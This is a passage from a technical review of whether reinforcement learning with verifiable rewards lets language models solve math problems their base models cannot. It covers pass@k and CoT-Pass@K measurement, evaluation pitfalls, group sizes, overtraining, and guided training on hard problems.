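Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses in two ways. First, they had a base model answer the 30 AIME 2024 problems repeatedly without writing any reasoning. They treated problems it got right occasionally, but less than about 5% of the time, as guessable and removed them. The comparison between the base and trained models looked similar on the remaining 18 problems and the full set. Second, they read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest solved problems, those with an accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K,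 the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the base model had at least one for five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

These checks suggest that guessing does not explain most of the base model's successes, but they cover few problems. Their results also depend on how strictly the reader judges the reasoning. One base model answer that Yue and colleagues print as an example of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors that cancel. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and reaches the correct answer of 73. A lenient reader would accept this solution because the formula is right, but a strict one would reject it because of the arithmetic.

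Programming is less exposed to this problem, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

### CoT-Pass@K

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts a rollout as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. The calculation is the standard pass@k estimate, but it uses the number of correct answers that also have correct reasoning instead of the number of correct answers. If 2 of 16 samples have correct answers but only one of those has correct reasoning, pass@4 is 45% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

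Reading hundreds of thousands of solutions by hand would take too long, so Wen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. They gave it each problem and solution and instructed it to check the steps one by one, list any errors under headings such as calculation, logic, concepts and missing steps, and then give a yes or no verdict. The judge read every solution three times. They reported results under three rules, which accept a solution if at least one, at least two or all three verdicts are yes.

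The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which the DAPO team had trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k grew and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems unlike those in the training set.

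Some of the base model's correct answers come from plainly unsound reasoning. In one AIME 2024 solution, it treats a rhombus as a square and misplaces the point where the diagonals cross, but still gets the correct answer of 480. In another, it writes a wrong volume formula, never finishes the calculation, and gives the correct answer of 104. Because there are a thousand possible answers, the second one more likely came from the training text than from luck.

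The case for CoT-Pass@K depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues list this as a key limitation, along with the focus on mathematics and the small number of trained models. They checked difficult cases by hand, mainly base model solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning. Such cases can confirm that the judge catches errors, but they do not measure how often it rejects sound solutions. They also report that, for every case they studied, at least one of the three rules gave the correct classification. This is a weak test because the "any" and "all" rules give opposite results whenever the three verdicts disagree, so one of them must be right.

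Wrong rejections are more likely to deny credit to a model whose sound solutions are rare. If the judge rejects 30% of sound solutions, a base model with one sound solution among 1,024 samples loses credit for the problem 30% of the time, while a trained model with ten almost never does. Instructing the judge to look for missing steps may widen this gap if the base model writes shorter solutions. Wrong acceptances can instead inflate the base model's score. If the judge accepts 1% of flawed solutions and 100 of the base model's samples reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, the model gets undeserved credit for the problem 63% of the time.

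Having the judge read each solution three times only partly helps. If the judge wrongly accepted 10% of flawed solutions and its errors were independent, requiring three yes verdicts would reduce that rate to 0.1%. But a judge that misses a subtle error once will probably miss it again. Accepting a solution on any yes verdict would raise the rate to as much as 27%. Mathematicians could find out which kind of error is more common by grading a sample of solutions from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

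Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO, which rewards only final answers, tends to favour sound reasoning if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 10% of rollouts are sound, and that sound rollouts are right 90% of the time and flawed ones 10% of the time. In a large group, a sound rollout then has an average advantage of +1.87 and a flawed one −0.21. But any rollout with the right answer gets +2.13, whether its reasoning is sound or flawed. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but many of its solutions still contained errors.

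The proof does not explain how a first sound solution appears. If the model never reasons soundly about a problem, the update has no sound reasoning to reinforce. A higher CoT-Pass@K at small k may therefore also reflect sharpening, but of the reasoning instead of the answer. Evidence of anything beyond sharpening has to come from large k, where the judge's errors matter most.

### Settings that hold one model back

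Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Yue and colleagues found that at temperatures above 1.0, the base model's text became less coherent and its results got worse, while the trained model's results barely changed. They used 0.6 for both models because both did well at that setting. A higher temperature would have made the trained model look broader by comparison.

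Small changes in temperature can shift pass@k by as much as the effects under study. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the trained model's pass@256 on 120 AIME problems was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. A fair comparison requires tuning the temperature separately for each model, on problems outside the test set.

The same prompt can also suit one model better than the other. A base model has had little or no practice with the chat format that most evaluations use. In the same study, forcing the base model to begin each answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2% and its pass@16 from 30% to 35%, with everything else unchanged. The base model could therefore solve more problems than its ordinary score suggested. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt without worked examples, which may have understated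 the base model's ability. They concluded that the base model solved more problems at large k, so correcting for this bias would strengthen their conclusion.

A rollout with correct reasoning can still be marked wrong because it lacks a valid final answer or reaches the length limit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that 41% of rollouts had no valid final answer at the start of training, compared with 3% at the selected checkpoint. If a model reasons correctly in 0.5% of attempts but leaves out the answer in 41% of those, its measured pass@256 falls from 72% to 53%. Training that only taught it to state its answers would then look like a gain in coverage. A length limit can instead lower the trained model's score. In that study, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens under a limit of 8,192, so the limit probably cut some of them short.

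Evaluators can check for these effects by reporting how many of each model's answers are missing or unfinished, and by repeating the base model's evaluation with a few different prompts. Repeated runs also show how much of a difference between models is noise. In the study, the base model's pass@1 on the same 120 problems ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across runs.

### Problems chosen because one model solved them

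A list of "newly solved" problems is usually the set of problems that one model failed and another solved. This selection exaggerates the second model's ability, because some problems are on the list only by luck.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested a base model, a trained model, and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid uses the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differ, at about 4% of positions, and samples from the base model everywhere else. On eight AIME problems, the hybrid succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, while the base and trained models failed all 16. The hybrid's accuracy on these problems was 12 out of 128, or 9.4%, but it fell to 3.6% with 256 samples per problem.

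Selection explains most of that fall. A problem enters the list only if the hybrid solves it at least once in 16 attempts, so its recorded accuracy in those attempts is at least 1/16, or 6.25%. If p were 3.6% for every problem, those with at least one success in 16 attempts would average 8.1% accuracy.

The other models' scores of zero also result from how the problems were selected. A model with p = 3.6% has a 56% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so the base and trained models might do as well as the hybrid in a new test. The researchers therefore do not count the eight problems as evidence that the hybrid can solve problems the trained model cannot.

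The remedy is to choose the problems with one set of samples and test every model on a new set. With 256 new samples, a model with p = 3.6% would almost certainly solve the problem at least once, and any remaining difference between models would be much more informative. The base model also needs new samples when the test set is made of problems it has failed. With p = 1%, it fails 128 times in a row 28% of the time, so some of these problems are within its reach. Researchers should also count the problems that the base model solved and the trained model did not. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, nearly as many training problems went from solved to unsolved as from unsolved to solved.

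### Predicting pass@k from fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 samples for each of 120 problems requires 1.2 million samples per model. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, developed a way to predict pass@k at large k from far fewer samples.

Evaluators commonly estimate pass@k at large k by plotting its values at small k on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line, but Kazdan and colleagues show why this often fails. The points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also bend beyond the measured range. In their tests, the extended line often rose above 100%.

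Their method estimates how difficulty varies across the benchmark. It assumes that the problems' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. It finds the α and β that best explain the observed counts of successes and failures, and then averages pass@k over the fitted curve:

predicted pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

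Here B is the beta function, which most statistical software can compute. The part of the curve near zero matters most. A benchmark with α = 1 and β = 9 and one with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 both have a pass@1 of 10%. The first has few problems with a tiny p, so its pass@k rises from 64% at k = 16 to 99% at k = 1,024. The second has many, so its pass@k rises only from 29% to 53% over the same range.

The method also gives hard problems more samples because they matter most. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. For a simplified version of the estimate, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the best number of samples for a problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). For predicting pass@100, a problem with p = 0.5% should therefore get about 30 times as many samples as one with p =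 5%.

The researchers tested the method on competition programming, mathematics and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that models are meant to refuse. They had 10,000 samples for each of 100 to 200 problems, but made predictions from only roughly 1 to 100 samples per problem. The new method's predictions were closer to the measured values than those of the straight line or of an earlier method that also fitted a beta distribution. The earlier method sorted observed success rates into ranges before fitting, and consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

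With only 10,000 samples per problem, the researchers could not check success probabilities below about 0.01%. Difficulty in a real benchmark may not follow a beta distribution, in which case the prediction converges to a wrong value with more data. The method also assumes independent attempts, so it does not cover a model that revises its answer after seeing an error message.

The predicted pass@k is an average over the benchmark, so it cannot identify which problems became solvable after training. A trained model could gain ten problems and lose ten others with no change in the prediction. The fit can estimate how many samples the base model would need to reach a given score, but it cannot test whether any problem is out of the base model's reach, because the beta distribution gives every problem a success probability above zero. The predicted pass@k therefore always approaches 100% as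 k grows.

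## Do these methods solve problems the base model could not?

Most studies of this question trained with small groups and rewarded each rollout independently. They provide a baseline for the newer methods but can't establish the effect of groups of 512 rollouts or pass@k objectives. A few studies from 2026 vary the group size or the objective and compare the results with the base model, though only over a limited range.

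### Base models catch up at large k

Yue and colleagues compared released RLVR models with their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained these models with GRPO on problems from GSM8K and MATH.

The base models overtook the trained ones at large k on every math benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128, or roughly 24 of the benchmark's 272 problems. The base models also overtook two trained models known for strong AIME results, one of them from the DAPO team, even though training had put those two as much as 30 points ahead at small k.

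As training went on, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell. The researchers also trained models with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and measured how far each model's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. The shortfall was large and similar for all six. These algorithms all reward each rollout separately, so the comparison does not cover pass@k training.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, often enabled small models to solve more problems than their base models could. RLVR has to start from solutions the model samples itself, so it lacks the outside source that supplies missing solutions in distillation.

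### Which crossings are more than noise

Estimated pass@k curves can cross by chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that separate error bars at each k can't rule this out. The estimates at k = 100 and k = 101 come from the same samples, so they tend to err in the same direction. Yang instead subtracts the base model's pass@k from the trained model's on each problem and builds a 95% confidence band for the whole curve of average differences. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

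Yang applied this test to nine public models on 1,000 problems, half from MATH-500 and half from the training set of the DeepScaleR model. The four SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues' study all fell behind their base models, at values of k between 25 and 74. But only the seven-billion-parameter model passed the test, and it did so narrowly. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the nine models passed.

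The losses may still be real. At k = 128, the three SimpleRL-Zoo models based on Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B trailed their base models by 2.5, 1.7 and 2.1 points, but 1,000 problems are too few to measure such differences reliably. For one of the other models, Yang calculated that a test of this size would detect the estimated loss only 21% of the time. Adding problems helps more than adding samples per problem. In simulations with about a million samples in total, a test with 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model detected a loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% for a test with 1,000 problems and 512 samples per problem.

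The length limit also matters. The table compares DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. A positive difference means the trained model did better.

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at largest k | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
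| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible but uncertain |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Passes the test |

A tight length limit cuts off more of the base model's answers, which makes the trained model look better by comparison. With a looser limit, the base model's disadvantage at k = 1 shrinks and the crossing of the two pass@k curves becomes clear. Correcting this error therefore strengthens the case that training reduced the model's coverage somewhat.

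Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set and drew 128 samples per problem with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Estimated crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | k = 22 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | k = 25 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | None |
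| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | k = 15 |

Both smaller models pass the test for a crossing, and neither larger model does. AceReason stays ahead of its base model throughout, so RLVR does not always push a model below its base within 128 samples. However, AceReason's lead has almost disappeared at 128 samples, the largest number measured.

The ProRL paper makes the main claim for widening, that RLVR expands what a model can solve if training runs for long enough. On Yang's problems, however, the ProRL model solves the equivalent of about 22 fewer problems than its base model at k = 128. This counts against the claim for mathematics but leaves it open for the logic puzzles and science problems also used in ProRL's training. On 542 coding problems, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the ProRL model had a higher pass@1 than its base model and no clear loss at larger k.

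### Problems gained and problems lost

A small change in average pass@k can hide large changes on individual problems. In Yang's example, the base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The ProRL model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the second. If both models had the same probability of solving the second problem, the chance that all 14 successes would come from the base model is about 1 in 24,000.

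Yang finds this split across the models in the study. On average, training helped on hard problems. Among problems the base model had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts, those that improved typically became two to seven times as likely to be solved. But the solve rate fell to zero on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model had solved, and these problems account for the whole loss at large k.

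More than 99% of the rollouts on these problems ended normally with a final answer, so unfinished or badly formatted answers do not explain the failures. The rollouts mostly gave the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. When Yang gave the trained models up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct base model solution and let them continue, they still failed on most of the problems.

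A formula from the theory of RLVR suggests why two equally hard problems can diverge. Suppose training raises the base model's probability for each answer to some power, multiplies the result by a bonus if the answer is correct, and rescales everything to add up to 1. Take a power of 4, a bonus of 3, and two problems on which the base model gives the correct answer 10% of the time:

- On the first problem, the other 90% goes to a single wrong answer. The correct answer's probability falls to 0.05%, and pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 6%.
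- On the second, the other 90% is spread over 90 wrong answers with 1% each. The correct answer's probability rises to 99.7%.

With a power of 1, which does not sharpen the base model's distribution, the correct answer would rise to 25% on both problems. Sharpening does damage here because a wrong answer is already the most likely.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives an explanation that depends on the group size, N. If a correct answer's probability is far below 1/N, most groups contain no example of it. Meanwhile, training makes the model's answers less varied, and the model may settle on another answer before training has reinforced the correct one. The losses should then be concentrated on problems the base model solves only rarely.

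By this reasoning, larger groups should protect more problems, because 1/N falls from 6.3% with 16 rollouts to 0.2% with 512. The paper's experiments test whether models show the predicted pattern of losses after GRPO training, but not whether the model commits to a wrong answer before it finds the right one. The explanation also doesn't fit every loss. At the success rate of Yang's two AIME problems, a group of 16 would contain a correct answer 84% of the time, so even small groups would usually find correct answers to problems like the one that dropped to zero.

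In their study of overtraining, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH training set, with eight rollouts per prompt, and drew 256 samples for each held-out test problem. After two passes, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had failed, but after 20 passes it solved 38. The final model also failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

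The contrast is sharper among the changes that are hardest to explain by luck. After 20 passes, only three of the newly solved problems had at least five correct answers in 256 samples, while 32 of the lost problems had at least five correct answers from the base model.

A few gains do look real. Over six checkpoints, the model solved 11 of the 265 problems at least five times in a single evaluation. These problems were held out, so the model cannot have found their answers by chance during training. But the base model might still have solved some of the 11 if given more than 256 attempts.

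The losses also occurred on problems outside the training set. Training never sampled answers to those problems, so the losses there cannot come from groups of rollouts that missed correct answers. Updates on the MATH problems must have changed how the model answers other problems, so prompt interference extends beyond the training set.

### A few decisions the base model would not make

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) examines what RL changes within a model's answers. Its main model is Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with GRPO and eight rollouts per prompt. Training raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. A hybrid that takes about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model reached 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain.

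The opening word alone, "Alright", recovers 35% of it, and the later choices add more. In the 38 successful answers examined, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were opening words or pauses such as "Wait". Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points lowered its pass@1 to 4.5%, so the benefit depends on making the right choice in context.

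The researchers also tried to reproduce the gain without training by sharpening the base model, using a sampling method that favours answers the model already makes likely. This raised pass@1 by about two points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. RLVR therefore did more than increase the probability of whole answers that were already likely under the base model.

That still doesn't mean that the trained model solved problems the base model could not. The table shows pass@k on the 120 AIME problems.

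| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

With 256 samples, the base models catch up with the RLVR-trained models. On this measure, the study supports the view that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent. The researchers say their findings do not establish that training created reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

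The 4B hybrid scored 5.9 points higher than the base model at k = 256, although the 95% confidence interval (−0.3 to 10.7 points) includes zero. Its 6.1-point lead over the trained model is statistically clearer, and it also gave more varied answers than that model. Much of the gain in pass@1 therefore seems achievable without the loss of variety, and a trained model's own pass@256 may understate the value of what it has learned.

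Using either the trained or the base model for each attempt, in proportions that matched the hybrid's pass@1, gave a pass@256 of 61.5%, lower than the hybrid's. The hybrid's benefit therefore came from combining the two models within an answer.

### Different tasks and training problems

Reinforcement learning may have more room to widen the range of problems a model can solve in tool use than in mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) measures success within k attempts and limits how many times the model may use a tool in each attempt. On one category of tasks, the base model solved 36.3% on a single attempt and the trained model solved 33.5%. The trained model overtook the base model near k = 4 and led by about four percentage points at k = 64, where the base model solved 77%.

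This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, and simple sharpening would not produce it, because sharpening should help most on the first attempt. The gap could close by 256 or 1,024 samples, though it was still growing at 64, where the measurements ended. In a simpler category, where two searches were enough, the trained model again led its base model by about four points. A model trained on example solutions came within one point of it, so RLVR was not the only way to get that gain. On MATH-500, which the tool training did not target, there was no consistent difference.

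Changing the order or choice of training problems may also help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum based on what the model can currently solve often improved pass@k at both small and large k, up to 256. Ordinary RLVR was less stable at k = 256. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a pass@256 of 53.3% on AIME 2025 both before and after ordinary RLVR.

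Much of the variation in such results consists of differences of one or two problems. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR solved one problem fewer than the base model on AIME 2024 and one more on AIME 2025. The base model's pass@256 was only 16.7% on AIME 2024 and 10.0% on AIME 2025, surprisingly low for a model designed for long reasoning. A short length limit or errors in parsing its answers might explain these scores, and either would weaken the comparison.

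### Does a larger group help?

Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using GRPO with group sizes of 4, 8 and 16. A fourth run added a weak penalty for drifting from the base model. Yang tested all four models on 3,000 new problems with k up to 4,096, which takes at least 12 million samples per model.

All four runs fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. This is the most thorough evidence that ordinary GRPO with small groups does not widen coverage, because the trained model had thousands of attempts to show a new ability. The same model trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates written solutions, stayed ahead of the base model at every k. As with distillation, the limit came from the training method, not the size of the model.

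In Yang's fitted model of the run with groups of eight, the trained model is 23.1 points ahead of the base model at k = 1 and 0.4 points behind at k = 256. The loss at k = 256 is too small to call a collapse, and most users would accept it for the gain at k = 1, but it counts against the claim that RLVR finds new solutions.

Yang's group sizes, 4 to 16, are also too small to test the argument for large groups. Many of the problems that separate the models at k = 200 have success probabilities of around 0.5% per sample. For such a problem, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is about 2% with 4 samples, 8% with 16, and 92% with 512.

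Cheng and colleagues used larger groups of rollouts on problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. With enough compute, larger groups improved coverage (best@4), but reliability (worst@4) was highest at 64 rollouts per prompt and lower at 256. Large groups also lowered average accuracy.

This is the best direct evidence that larger groups help a model solve more of the hardest problems. But it compares group sizes with one another, and 128 failures do not prove that the base model cannot solve a problem. Larger groups may only have found rare answers that the base model could already produce and made them common enough to appear in four attempts. A stricter test would draw a few thousand new samples from the base model on the problems that only the large-group model solved.

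Improving on the hardest problems can also reduce coverage of other problems. In another set of runs, the researchers compared groups of 8 and 64 rollouts per prompt on different mixtures of 5,000 training problems. Training only on problems the base model had failed 128 times made the model much worse at easier problems. Replacing half the training set with problems the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time largely prevented this and reduced performance on the hard problems only slightly. Adding problems the base model already solved most of the time did not help.

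*BroRL* reported only pass@1, so these experiments don't show whether a model trained with N = 512 would still outperform a base model given thousands of attempts.

### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen and colleagues argue that RLVR loses coverage because most of its updates come from problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts on average, its pass@256 is practically 100%. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can't meaningfully raise pass@256, and it may make the model's answers less varied. They call this overtraining.

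The share of groups with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16% early in training to 64% at the end. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the last three-quarters of the run, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Stopping earlier avoided part of the loss. In a related run that gave less weight to correct answers, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4%, close to the base model's 78.5%, but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points. Some of the narrowing in other studies may come from training for too long with small groups.

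To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained only on groups with a particular number of correct rollouts. Training on groups with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model on two harder benchmarks, even though such groups can only discourage wrong answers. Training on groups with one, four or eight correct rollouts tended to lower pass@256, and the drop tended to grow with the number of correct rollouts.

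The argument goes too far if every problem with one success in eight rollouts counts as solved. A problem with p = 0.1% has a pass@256 of only 23%. A group of eight rollouts on such a problem includes a success less than 1% of the time, but a large training set may contain many of these problems, and their lucky successes are the ones that could widen coverage. The researchers' own method allows for this uncertainty.

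That method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@k. Before sampling, it treats every value of p as equally likely. After m successes in N rollouts, it averages the pass@k prompt weight, k(1 − p)^(k−1), over the values of p that remain plausible. For a group with no success, this gives

k(N + 1) / (N + k)

With N = 8 and k = 16, the weight is 6.0. It falls to 2.1 after one success, 0.66 after two and 0.19 after three. With four or more successes, BBG makes no update. BBG is therefore a form of pass@k training that also allows for how uncertain p remains after eight rollouts.

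The table compares BBG with the base model and with REINFORCE on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Benchmark | Base pass@1 | BBG pass@1 | Base pass@256 | REINFORCE pass@256 | BBG pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, BBG preserved the base model's coverage but did not widen it. Its pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's, while its pass@1 was 9 to 13 points higher. This is clearly better than REINFORCE, which lost 4 to 10 points of pass@256 on the same benchmarks.

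Only AIME 2025 shows a larger gain, but its ten points amount to three of 30 problems in a single training run. The researchers note that 256 samples is a fairly small budget for problems this hard. Yue and colleagues saw trained models fall behind their base models on AIME at k = 1,024, so the gain might not last at that budget.

BBG also combines two changes, weighting the problems and reducing the reward for correct answers to 30% of its usual strength. Reducing the reward alone left pass@256 equal to the base model's on AIME 2025 and below it on the other three benchmarks. In this one comparison, the weights therefore seem to account for the rest of the improvement.

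Large groups would make the weights more accurate. One success in eight suggests that a problem is fairly easy, so BBG cuts its weight by almost two-thirds. One success in 512 shows that the problem is hard, and the same formula would give it a weight of 15.1 out of a possible 16. A pass@k objective with large groups could therefore focus training on rare answers once they are found, which it cannot do reliably with eight rollouts. The researchers did not test this combination.

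Other results for pass@k training compare it with ordinary training, so they leave open whether the base model could solve the same problems. PKPO found answers to many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on which ordinary training stalled, but this does not show how many a base model would solve in the same number of attempts. HORA's gain of four AIME problems at k = 1,024 is likewise relative to training with equal groups, not the base model.

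*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL) does compare its method with the base model, and its results are the most favourable to widening in mathematics. MaxRL beat the base model's pass@k in seven of eight comparisons. However, it used only 16 rollouts per prompt, so these results do not show how its objective would perform with 512.

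## Problems on which no rollout succeeds

If each rollout is correct with probability p, the first success takes 1/p rollouts on average, which is 1,000 at p = 0.001 and a million at p = 0.000001. The table also shows how many visits a problem needs, on average, before a group contains a success. The last column gives the generation time at 72.4 rollouts per second, the speed *BroRL* reports for a small model on 64 GPUs.

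| Success probability (p) | Rollouts to first success | Visits at N = 16 | Visits at N = 512 | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 seconds |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63 | 2.5 | 14 seconds |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 625 | 20 | 2.3 minutes |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 1,954 | 3.8 hours |

With groups of 512, a long training run can find correct answers to problems with p = 0.01%. If p is one in a million, finding one correct answer to each of 1,000 problems would occupy the 64 GPUs for about 160 days. The trainer also can't tell in advance which problems would yield a correct answer with more sampling, because a few thousand failures in a row are almost as likely when p is one in a million as when it is zero.

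Raising the token limit can fix some of these failures with less compute than sampling more attempts. In *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, made eight attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. It failed every attempt on 33.1% of them with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, but on only 10.6% with a limit of 64,000. Many of the failures at the lower limit therefore came from running out of tokens.

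### Why a new objective does not help

Pass@k objectives change how much a success counts, so they don't help when every rollout in a group fails. The rewards are then all equal, and the estimated gradient is zero for any k.

*POPE* tested this on problems that the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. Raising k lowered both the average reward and the share of problems solved within eight attempts. The researchers also blame pass@k training for giving credit to wrong rollouts, which reduces their contrast with the rare correct ones. This second explanation depends on the estimator, because PKPO's baseline removes that credit.

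Rewarding varied token choices made the model's choices more and more random, and it solved about as few problems as with ordinary training. Loosening the clip to give rare correct answers a larger effect had the same result.

Training on easier problems could in principle raise p on the hard ones. *POPE* mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. At first the model improved faster on the hard problems than when it trained on them alone, but it levelled off at a lower success rate. A smaller experiment paired one hard problem with one easy one. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, but an equally easy but unrelated problem slowed it considerably, which is another case of prompt interference.

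### Starting from part of a solution

Giving the model part of a solution can make success far more likely. Suppose a problem requires ten key decisions and the model gets each right a quarter of the time. It then solves the problem in about one in a million rollouts. If the trainer supplies the first seven decisions, only three remain, and the success rate rises to 1 in 64.

*POPE* applies this idea with solutions written by people or taken from another source. For each hard problem, the trainer tries beginnings of different lengths and keeps the shortest one from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, it uses a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without such a beginning in the prompt. Because the supplied text is part of the prompt, the model trains only on text it generates.

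The table shows the results on the hard problems after training, with pass@1 followed by pass@16. The models had no guide in these tests.

| Training problems | Ordinary training | With guides added |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 15.5 / 42.5 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 / 23.8 | 14.3 / 38.9 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2 / 25.1 | 14.0 / 36.4 |

The model therefore keeps the ability without the guide, and guides help most when easy problems would otherwise dominate the training. Training with guides also helped on new problems. A model trained only on hard problems reached a pass@1 of 37.8% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) when trained with guides and 31.0% when trained without them.

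However, the base model could already solve many of the hard problems on rare attempts. When retested on the problems it had failed 128 times, it had a pass@1 of 0.57% and a pass@16 of 7.4%. Ordinary training with only eight rollouts per prompt then raised pass@16 to 32.9% without outside help. Guides added another ten points. The runs do not show how much of that ten-point difference groups of 512 rollouts could have closed, though an average success rate of 0.57% is well within the range where large groups find answers.

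Without a guide, the model has to get through the opening steps of a problem by itself. The researchers think practice with a guide still helps because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a guided rollout that reworks the supplied steps also gives the model practice near the start of the problem. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the guide. It then solved more problems with the guide but had a lower pass@32 without it, as their explanation predicts.

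After supervised training on the full solutions, the model had a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@16 of 12.4% on the hard problems, far below the results of ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Reusing the model's own rare successes

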